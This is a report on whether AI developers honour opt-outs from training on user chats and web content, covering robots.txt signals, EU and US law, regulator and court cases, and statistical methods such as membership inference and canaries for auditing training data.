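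At the time, publishers could only be sure of keeping their pages from Google's search organisation by leaving Google Search. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google began letting sites opt out of its AI search features in June 2026. However, showing a page in an AI answer is a different use from training the model that writes the answer, so opting out of one may not opt a site out of the other.

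### A shared signal for training

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a common training opt-out in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification to the IETF the same day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
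Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. Owners would no longer have to find and name every developer's crawler. The signal looks like a crawler's name because Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise. That is a problem for formats that add a new kind of line, such as the one Illyes and Thomson propose. The `*` group never applies to the new signal, so even a site that has closed itself to all crawlers has not stated a preference about training.

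| Company | When it will honour the signal | What the company has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Covers training; a separate setting covers grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Will count as blocking Google-Extended, so also covers grounding in Gemini |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Covers foundation model training; existing crawler rules stay |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | Support across its services will take time |
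| Meta | No commitment | Supports publishers' ability to express preferences |

A training crawler that respects the signal will still fetch the page, but the developer is then supposed to leave the page out of training. If owners adopt the signal and drop their GPTBot rules, they will no longer be able to check from their logs whether their opt-out is honoured and will have to trust the developer. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says the signal will not replace the controls OpenAI already offers, so owners can keep both.

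Microsoft's switch to new preferences could undo some existing opt-outs. Microsoft currently treats two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, but will stop on 1 March 2027. Pages without a new preference will then allow grounding by default. According to Sasson, Microsoft will also ignore the old tags across a whole site as soon as it finds either of the new preferences anywhere on it. An owner who updates a few pages first could therefore remove the protection from all the others.

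The IETF has not approved Kelley's draft. Its working group on AI preferences has been slowly developing a different format. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* history shows that the group moved its deadline for finished specifications from August 2025 to August 2026. When the second deadline arrived, Keller and Thomson published another draft. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called the companies' decision to adopt Kelley's version before any review "the antithesis" of how standards should develop.

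Springer also objected that the proposal treats training as allowed unless a site refuses. Keller and Thomson's draft classes the preference of a site that has stated nothing as "unknown" and does not specify how recipients should treat it. In practice, a developer that trains on every page except those whose sites have refused is treating an unknown preference as permission.

Search has been especially hard to agree on. By March 2026 the IETF group had removed contested wording on search and AI output from its drafts, but the August draft again defines a search category. A site that allows search would also allow companies to train models on its pages, provided they use those models only to find pages and direct people to them. Generating summaries does not count as search. A site could therefore allow ordinary search and refuse the training that Collins described for AI Overviews, although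 Google would still be free to ignore that preference.

### The duty under EU law

European copyright law gives some of these signals legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect.

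The Act does not list the signals that count. The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable formats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they respect reservations.

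This makes the IETF's unfinished work more important than its voluntary status suggests. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary for use both where a stated preference creates legal obligations and where it does not. If European regulators accept a format as a valid way to reserve rights, a developer that ignores it may be infringing copyright, even if the IETF document leaves compliance to the developer's discretion.

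The European right to opt out belongs to the copyright holder, who may not control the website. An illustrator whose drawing appears on a client's site can't edit that site's robots.txt. The code's commitment covers crawlers that a developer runs or has others run for it, but there is no equivalent commitment for datasets the developer obtains ready-made. A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes even if the copyright holder objects. A dataset compiled that way can later reach a commercial developer, but the developer makes its own copies when it downloads the dataset, so the original opt-out should still apply to those copies.

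## What have courts and regulators found about actual practice?

No court or regulator appears to have publicly found that a leading AI developer trained a model on the conversations of users who had opted out. Investigators have caught companies using photos and voice recordings in ways their users had not agreed to, and a jury has held Google liable for collecting data after people turned a setting off. These cases carry different weight. A jury reaches a verdict after both sides have argued over the evidence, but companies that settle usually admit nothing, and a lawsuit that has not reached trial contains only one side's account.

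### When a false promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose a developer says it does not train on chats once a user turns a setting off, but a bug then adds a month of opted-out chats to a training set. The statement was false, reasonable users would have believed it, and some probably wrote things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The developer may have broken the law even though the error was unintentional.

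Exceptions to an opt-out are harder to judge. The FTC has long held that fine print does not cure a misleading headline claim. It could therefore argue that a switch appearing to stop training is deceptive if a thumbs-up silently overrides it. The developer would answer that its help pages disclose the exception. Both arguments are reasonable, and much would depend on what users saw when they made the choice.

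The law also limits what a company can do by rewriting its terms. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers anyway, and then revised its policy to allow this. The FTC considered it an unfair practice in itself to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies about the same practice. Anthropic's 2025 change looks safer on this point than a silent revision would have been, because it covered only new or resumed chats and presented each user with a choice.

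The FTC generally can't fine a company for deceiving people unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule that carries penalties. Google paid $22.5 million over Safari because it was already under such an order. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, so they rely on state consumer law, contract or privacy claims.

### What investigators can demand

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and send employees to testify. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. People who sue have similar tools once their case reaches discovery, when each side must give relevant evidence to the other.

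To check whether a training opt-out was honoured, an investigator could ask for the record of a user's setting on a given day, the code that filters out opted-out chats, the list of datasets used in a training run, and the messages engineers exchanged when something went wrong. Outsiders can't get any of these. The testimony about Google's search data came from this kind of compelled evidence.

The powers have practical limits. Investigators have to know what to ask for, and a company may not have kept the relevant logs. Courts often seal commercially sensitive evidence, so the public may never see it even when the other side does. An investigation can also remain undisclosed for years. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI became public in July 2023 only because *The Washington Post* obtained the agency's 20-page demand for information, which included questions about training data.

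### Photos that trained a face recognition system

The closest precedent for a broken promise about AI training is the FTC's case against Everalbum, a small company whose Ever app stored people's photos and videos online. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for everyone outside Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off until April 2019.

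Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public collections to build datasets for developing the face recognition it sold to business customers. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

NBC News reported in May 2019 that Ever was using its users' photos in a face recognition business, which probably drew the FTC's attention. Ever settled with the FTC in January 2021 without admitting the allegations, and the order became final that May. The company paid nothing, as is usual for a first offence, but it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

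The requirement to delete the models matters most for AI. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept much of their value in its trained models. Losing those models was a serious loss, but one Everalbum could survive. A court would find it much harder to order a large developer to destroy a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because a small fraction of its training data should not have been used.

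### Children's voices and Alexa

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, keeps recordings of what people say to it, and Amazon told parents they could delete their children's. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, when parents did so, Amazon removed the audio but kept written transcripts in some of its databases. By default it also kept children's recordings indefinitely.

Amazon's retention of children's Alexa recordings broke the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to delete children's data when a parent asks and to keep it no longer than they reasonably need it. Amazon had said it kept recordings partly to improve Alexa. The FTC replied that children speak differently from adults, and that the recordings had given Amazon a valuable database for training Alexa to understand them.

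Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but denied breaking the law. It also had to delete some recordings and inactive child profiles, and accept a ban on improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The terms covered stored data and future training, but not the speech models Amazon had already built.

Outsiders found part of the problem first. In May 2019 CNET reported that Amazon kept transcripts after users deleted the audio, and children's advocacy groups complained to the FTC about the children's version of Amazon's speaker. That summer Amazon confirmed in a letter to Senator Chris Coons that it kept the transcripts. A settlement took four more years.

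The FTC announced a case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, on the same day as the Alexa case. It alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent, among other privacy failures. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

In both the Everalbum and Alexa cases, the company kept data it should have deleted, then trained on it. A company that still holds a photo or transcript can train on it years later, and an engineer assembling a dataset may not know that someone asked for it to be deleted.

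### The verdict over Google's activity switch

Google continued to receive data about what people did in other companies' apps after they turned off Web & App Activity, a switch in their Google account settings. The developers of those apps, which included Uber, Venmo and Instagram, had built in Google's analytics software. Many people who turned the switch off had assumed that Google would stop collecting this data.

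Users filed a class action, *Rodriguez v. Google*, in July 2020, which covered about 98 million people. Google argued that the switch controlled only what it saved in a user's account, and that it had respected the setting because it stored the data under identifiers not linked to anyone's account. It also said its terms explained this.

Anyone with the right equipment could have seen an app send data to Google, but discovery also produced evidence of what Google's employees thought about it. In January 2025 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to end the case before trial, citing internal messages that suggested Google had been "intentionally vague" about the difference between data inside and outside an account. Some employees had worried that the truth might alarm users.

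On 3 September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found Google liable for two kinds of invasion of privacy under California law and awarded $425.7 million, or a little over $4 per person. It rejected a third claim, under the state's computer fraud law, and awarded no punitive damages. The plaintiffs had asked for more than $31 billion. Google said the decision was based on a misunderstanding of how its products work and that it would appeal.

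The verdict shows how a jury may treat a defence that rests on a narrow definition, though it does not show that Google trained an AI model on this data. Several AI developers have settings with similar gaps between what the switch seems to do and what the terms allow.

Google had already agreed in November 2022 to pay 40 US states $391.5 million to settle a case over a similar misunderstanding. The Associated Press had reported in August 2018 that Google still stored people's locations after they turned off a setting called Location History, because another setting, Web & App Activity, also recorded them. Google said the case concerned outdated policies that it had since changed.

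### The UK regulator's two years with AI developers

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has taken the broadest official look at AI developers' data practices. Unlike the FTC, the ICO does not need to show that a company made a false statement, because UK law requires companies to have a valid legal reason for using personal data and gives people the right to object to some uses of it.

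The ICO began with a consultation in January 2024, which drew more than 200 responses. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*, Almond (2024) announced the results for the regulator and reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO said that developers must have effective ways for people to exercise their rights over data in training sets, outputs and the model itself. The ICO found disagreement about how to build this into a system, and little evidence, particularly from technology firms. Only six people or organisations seem to have answered the survey question on the subject, and three of them agreed with the ICO.

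Some early interventions changed what companies did. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on British users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, then resumed that September with a simpler objection form. LinkedIn suspended AI training on British members' data the same month, after the ICO raised concerns. The ICO cited its work with Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) and wrote that its interventions "stop data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations".

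In 2025 the ICO set up a formal programme to supervise companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other AI products. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). One was xAI, but the ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok. The investigation concerns the use of personal data and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

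The ICO published the results on 8 October 2026 in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had all changed their practices or promised to. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the five topics the work covered: transparency, the lawful basis for using data, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and "special category" data, such as information about health or religion.

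DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) groups the changes into clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The second category bears on opt-outs, and could cover anything from a working objection form to a reliable process for removing someone's data before the next training run.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would add details about its training data, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents, including its legitimate interests assessment. In that assessment, a company weighs its reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned.

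Both examples improve what companies write down. Apple's could be useful because a regulator can check an exclusion filter more easily once the company has had to describe it. But Anthropic's change is mainly for people whose data the company collects from elsewhere, such as the web, rather than for users who have switched training off.

DIGIT, Stan and Privacy Laws & Business report no finding on whether any of the ten developers had failed to act on an objection or had trained on an opted-out chat. Their accounts also don't make clear whether ICO staff inspected training systems or relied on what the companies told them. The examples suggest that the ICO reviewed documents and explanations, which could improve the developers' promises without testing whether developers keep them. The ICO could go further, because it has the legal power to carry out compulsory audits.

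The ICO says it is monitoring whether the ten companies deliver. Its sanctions for a first offence are much heavier than the FTC's, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not use them often. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO*, a page from a campaign to reform the regulator, states that the ICO took "regulatory action" on one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. Many complaints are presumably minor or mistaken, so this is not a failure rate, but a user who suspects that a developer ignored an opt-out can't count on a complaint leading to an investigation.

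The ICO acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection law, and it is raising the matter with the government. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, notes that one unsolved problem is how someone can have their details removed from a model already trained on them.

Whether a model contains personal data therefore affects people's legal rights. If it does, their rights over their data may extend to the model, and deleting a chat from storage may not be enough; otherwise, those rights may end with the dataset. Jameson writes that none of the legal conditions for using special category data fits model development neatly, yet developers that gather data on a large scale are likely to collect some. The same must be true of chats, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses.

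### Accusations against AI developers

A lawsuit against LinkedIn shows why accusations about AI training deserve caution. LinkedIn introduced a setting for AI training in August 2024 and updated its privacy policy the following month. In January 2025 a Premium customer filed a class action, alleging that LinkedIn had shared customers' private messages with other companies to train AI. The plaintiff dropped the case nine days later. His lawyers said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it did not use private messages to train AI.

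The suspicion was reasonable given how LinkedIn had handled the change, but it was apparently wrong. LinkedIn held the evidence that settled the question, and the public has not seen it. The lawyers had a strong incentive to continue if that evidence was weak, so their withdrawal is a fairly persuasive sign that it was not.

Class actions filed against OpenAI in 2026 concern children's data and human review of chats, neither of which is the same as training on opted-out conversations. OpenAI's terms allow staff to read chats for purposes such as investigating abuse, even after a user opts out, so proof that people read them would not show that the chats were used for training. Children's data is a separate issue because COPPA can require a parent's consent regardless of account settings.

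Websites have made more direct accusations. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit also complained that Anthropic, unlike developers that pay Reddit for access, had no arrangement for learning which posts users had deleted. Anthropic disputed the claims. If Reddit's server logs support its count, they would be evidence that Anthropic's data collection did not match what it had said.

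The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files. It argued that this amounted to bypassing a technical barrier, which US copyright law forbids. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. He did not decide whether OpenAI had ignored the files, and Ziff Davis could still pursue its claims of copyright infringement. But the ruling leaves American site owners with one fewer legal way to enforce robots.txt.

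### The order to keep deleted chats

In a copyright infringement suit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. The publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete.

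The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". Judge Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI said it held the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those already saved. The publishers later won access to a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, a decision Judge Stein upheld in January 2026.

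For more than four months, the order stopped OpenAI from erasing private chats that people had deleted and expected to be gone. Most of those people probably never heard about the case. OpenAI did not break its promise by obeying, since its terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons, and the order is not evidence that it trained on the chats. A promise to delete data depends on the courts as well as the company, but neither can access data that the company never stored.

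### Why the lack of a confirmed case shows little

The absence of a public finding against a leading developer is reassuring only if someone would probably have discovered a breach. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has trained on opted-out chats. If 90% of such breaches came to light, hearing nothing would lower that estimate to about 2%. If only 5% did, the estimate would fall to about 19%.

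Nobody knows what share of violations is discovered, but the history of these cases suggests that it is low. Everalbum sold a face recognition product, which gave reporters a reason to ask where the faces came from. Amazon admitted to keeping transcripts when a senator asked, and researchers could observe the data that Google's software sent. A chat wrongly included in a training set doesn't show up in the user's account and may never lead to recognisable output.

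Employees are the most likely people to disclose a breach. Many engineers at a large developer handle training data, some would object to a deliberate breach, and former staff have criticised their employers in public, so a policy of ignoring opt-outs would be hard to keep secret for long. A filter failure that lasted six weeks would be much easier to miss, and the engineers who found it might fix it without telling anyone outside the company.

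## Can outsiders detect that a model was trained on excluded data?

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model was trained on particular data, but researchers do not appear to have shown this for an opted-out user's chats. The tests work best when the auditor planted the data at random before training, has plenty of it, and can see the probabilities the model assigns to words. One ordinary conversation usually changes a model too little to detect.

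### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether particular data was in a model's training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied it to classifiers that Google and Amazon trained for customers as a service, using datasets that included hospital discharge records. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's outputs for its training records differed from its outputs for other records.

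Language models show a similar difference, because training makes the training text more probable. An auditor can look for it in four steps.

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next.
2. Average the logarithms of these probabilities. The result with its sign reversed is called the loss, and a low loss means that the model predicts the text well.
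3. Correct for how predictable the text is anyway. One way is to subtract the loss from that of a reference model trained without the text.
4. Flag the text if the corrected score passes a threshold.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average loss of 1.54 per token. A reference model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, for an average loss of 2.00. The gap of 0.46 is weak evidence that the first model trained on the phrase, because the first model might just be better overall. Real gaps are usually much smaller.

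A lower threshold catches more training texts but also wrongly flags more texts from outside the training set. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUROC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The false-positive rate matters more when an auditor is deciding whether to accuse a developer, and the auditor can only measure it with texts that are known to be outside the training set and otherwise resemble the suspect texts.

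### How an unfair comparison produces false positives

Early tests for whether a language model was trained on a given text looked more accurate than they were because the comparison texts were newer than the training texts. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles written before a model's training as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the comparison. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues found that a leading test reached an AUROC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but about 0.5, which is chance level, on Wikipedia text that the model's developers had randomly split into training and held-out portions.

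They then replaced the older WikiMIA articles with Wikipedia text that the model also had not trained on. The test still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.7, so it was detecting the age of the text.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark, *OLMo-Detect*, from the published training data of the OLMo 2 models. They compared texts the models had trained on with texts they had not, matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A simple program that used only the words, not the model, could not tell the groups apart. Of the 18 membership tests they tried, the best averaged an AUROC of 0.68. Scores improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters but levelled off at 32 billion, so detection may not get much easier with larger models. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUROC of some tests changed by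 as much as 0.42.

### Why the false-positive rate may be unknowable

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better matching can't fully solve this problem. An auditor needs to know how often the test would wrongly flag a model trained without the data. To measure that directly, the auditor would have to train the same model many times without the data and count the false alarms. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training set and couldn't afford the training.

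Auditors therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a fault in each. Texts published after the model's training differ from the suspect text in subject and style. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but if the developer collected that source a year earlier, none of them were in the training set. Unpublished drafts of the suspect text avoid both problems but usually differ in quality from the final version.

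Publication can also cause false positives, because other texts repeat details from the published work. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. An auditor could compare how well a model predicts the real book with how well it predicts a copy in which the hero is Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still predict the real one better, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites often mention Harry Potter. The auditor would then wrongly accuse a developer who had removed every page of the novels.

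The side-effects objection is weaker for private chats, because strangers don't write reviews of them. It still applies when a user pastes in an email or code that exists elsewhere. A fair comparison for one person's chats is also hard to define, since other people's chats differ in subject and style.

### Planting data at random

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a canary, distinctive data planted so that its later effect on a model reveals that the developer used it in training. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden in the page's code. After the model's release, an auditor ranks the published number against the unused ones by how probable the model finds them. If the number ranks among the top *k* of *N* possibilities, then

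false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

If a model was trained without the published number, its ranking of the *N* candidates does not depend on which one was randomly chosen, so the published number has at most a *k* in *N* chance of ranking in the top *k*. Treating a rank in the top 1% as evidence of training therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, even if the auditor knows nothing about how the developer trained the model. This holds only if the choice was truly random and the number did not influence anything else in the training data.

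They also accept as evidence watermarks, which spread a random pattern through the wording of a text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. If a chatbot reproduced a page of someone's private diary, that would be very strong evidence that it was trained on the diary. But models memorise only some of their training text, so failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

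Randomly planted marks can look natural. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed *RepoMark* for programmers who publish code. It generates several natural-looking names for a variable, picks one at random for the published version and keeps the others secret. An auditor later uses the model's probabilities to rank the published names against the secret ones, then adds up the ranks across all the files. With the false-positive rate capped at 5%, RepoMark identified over 90% of the small code collections that the researchers had used in training, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method. Commercial developers often withhold the probabilities that the test needs, though Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order their release.

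### One document or many

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much trace a document leaves in a model. The researchers repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which document in each pair to insert into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's released model, which was trained on otherwise identical data in the same order.

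When a document new to the model was inserted once, each of its tokens became about 2% more probable on average, and in 85% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. But documents varied so much that the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. An improved version detected 8.8%.

Combining documents makes detection much easier. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the usual 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the training data. This is close to a best case, because the test used a reference model that differed only in the suspect documents, which no outsider has. When the reference was instead the public version of OLMo 2 from before the training stage, the same test needed 87 pairs.

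Repetition also makes detection easier. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught about 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These percentages are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. After the institute's full fine-tuning procedure for turning the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

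Training a model on some scientific papers also made *other* scientific papers more probable. That increase was nearly twice the additional increase from being in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers from outside the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A test of a chatbot's opt-out would presumably have the same problem, because training on millions of opted-in chats would make the excluded chats more probable too. Collecting more chats would not correct this error.

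### Dataset inference and the search for a fair comparison

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts. In Maini and colleagues' version, an author supplies some texts they suspect were used in training and some unpublished texts of the same kind. The auditor runs many weak membership tests on half of each group and fits a simple model to find which tests are useful for this kind of text. The auditor then scores the other halves and checks whether their averages differ by more than chance would explain.

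Maini and colleagues tested the method on models with known training data. It correctly identified every training collection they tried and produced no false positives, but it needed about 1,000 passages, and they used a fairly lenient significance threshold of 10%. It also needs an unpublished comparison set, so Zhang and colleagues' objections apply to it directly. Most chatbot users couldn't supply such a set, since few have a thousand realistic messages that they wrote but never sent.

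Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) found a partial way round this in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. Many documents already contain strings that are random by construction, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and the hashes that programmers use to label versions of files. An auditor can generate as many fake strings as needed in the same format and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real ones. These strings are in effect canaries that nobody had to plant, so the method works on existing models.

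Rossi and colleagues compared each real identifier with 127 fakes. With 100 identifiers per collection, their test on the Pythia and OLMo models flagged every collection they tried that had been used in training and none that had been excluded. They ran only seven checks on excluded data, too few to establish a low false-positive rate on their own. The stronger reason to trust the method is that the fakes come from the same random process as the real identifiers. The two must match closely, because even wrong capitalisation in the fakes caused false positives.

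A programmer's chats may well contain suitable strings, for example in pasted error messages, but most people's do not. Zhang and colleagues' point about publication can also apply here. If a file hash in a chat also appears in a public bug report, a developer could have learned it there.

In November 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) addressed the error rates themselves in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*. Their method divides each document into passages, combines several membership scores for each passage, and gives extra weight to the few that stand out. It then compares the document with *n* documents known to be outside the training set:

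p = (1 + number of comparison documents that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If a suspect document outscores all 99 comparison documents, for example, *p* is 0.01. Niu and colleagues prove that a cutoff of *p* ≤ 0.01 wrongly flags at most 1% of excluded documents. They also provide a test for a whole collection and a procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations in a list of suspects.

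The proofs assume that the comparison documents and the excluded suspect documents are interchangeable, which Zhang and colleagues say outsiders usually can't guarantee. Niu and colleagues calculate how much the error rates can rise when this assumption is only roughly true, but their framework still depends on a fair comparison. In one experiment, filling the comparison set with unusually long answers pushed the share of false accusations above its 10% limit.

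Their results also suggest that fine-tuning data can be much easier to detect than pretraining data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method detected 16% of the scientific papers used in pretraining and 53% of the medical questions and answers that the researchers used to fine-tune a small model. However, the fine-tuning test compared the model with its earlier version, which a commercial developer may never release. It also required some examples already known to be in the training data.

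Other researchers have tried to detect training data without using probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of a collection and measures how much its answers on the rest change. This requires the developer to let customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) does not work if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples, so it would not work for a filter failure that let in six weeks of a user's chats from one year, or about 12% of them.

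### Behavioural canaries

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is harder to check, because learning from ratings can change how a model answers without making it memorise any text. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), three Google researchers, proposed in *Behavioral Canaries* to test this stage by planting a habit and looking for signs that the model has learned it.

The promise they tested is narrower than a chatbot's training opt-out. It allows a developer to train on a user's question, the answer and the rating, but not on the document the user supplied. In their test, the developer who breaks the promise also trains on the document.

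1. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, a short label followed by random characters.
2. The auditor asks a question about each document and adds an instruction: if the document contains the marker, put a particular odd string near the start of the answer. The most effective strings looked like a signature in random capital letters.
3. When the marker is present, the auditor rates answers with the odd string slightly more favourably than answers without it. The ratings are adjusted so that marked and unmarked documents get about the same average.
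4. The developer trains a reward model on the ratings and uses it to fine-tune the chatbot.
5. The auditor takes new documents, makes a copy of each with the marker added, and reads the probability that the chatbot would produce the odd string.

The audit score is the average, over many documents, of

log P(odd string | document with marker) − log P(odd string | same document without marker)

A positive score suggests that the model has learned to connect the marker with the string, which is more likely if the developer trained on the documents.

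Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two datasets, 50 with a compliant procedure and 50 with a violating one. Planted examples made up 1% of the training data. They set the threshold so that 10% of the compliant models failed. For comparison, they tried ordinary text canaries (random strings placed in the documents) on 60 models.

| Test | AUROC | Violations detected | 90% interval for detection |
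|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural canary, question answering | 0.76 | 67% | 33% to 77% |
| Behavioural canary, meeting summaries | 0.76 | 60% | 43% to 71% |
| Text canary, question answering | 0.54 | 10% | 3% to 37% |

The text canaries flagged violating models exactly as often as compliant ones, which is no better than chance. The behavioural canaries clearly helped somewhat to tell the two apart, but the interval around the headline figure of 67% is very wide.

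The trace was faint even when the test worked. On the question-answering data, the marker made the odd string only about 8% more probable. The reward model had learned a strong preference for the string, but the chatbot picked up little of it. Some violating models showed a clear effect and others were indistinguishable from compliant ones, so asking more questions of a model the test had missed probably wouldn't help.

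The share of planted data mattered most. The signal weakened when Chen and colleagues cut the share from 1% to 0.5%, and it had almost vanished at 0.1%. They argue that 1% is achievable because reinforcement-learning datasets are small, citing examples of about 31,000 and 144,000 interactions, which would need roughly 310 and 1,440 planted examples. But if a developer used 10 million chats, an auditor would need 100,000 planted examples to remain after the developer filtered the data and removed duplicates. The experiments assumed that neither step removed any planted examples.

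The models were also small, with around 2 billion parameters or fewer, and a program rather than people supplied the ratings. The audit requires token probabilities, which OpenAI and Google have offered to developers for some models but could withdraw. Without them, an auditor could ask the model for many answers and count how often the string appears, but this would take far more queries and be less sensitive.

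Setting the threshold would also be difficult in practice. Chen and colleagues had 50 compliant models to calibrate it against, but an auditor of a commercial chatbot has none, which is the same objection Zhang and colleagues raised. The auditor could perhaps rank the planted pairing of marker and string against random pairings that were never planted. That should give a known false-positive rate, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

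### What a positive result is worth

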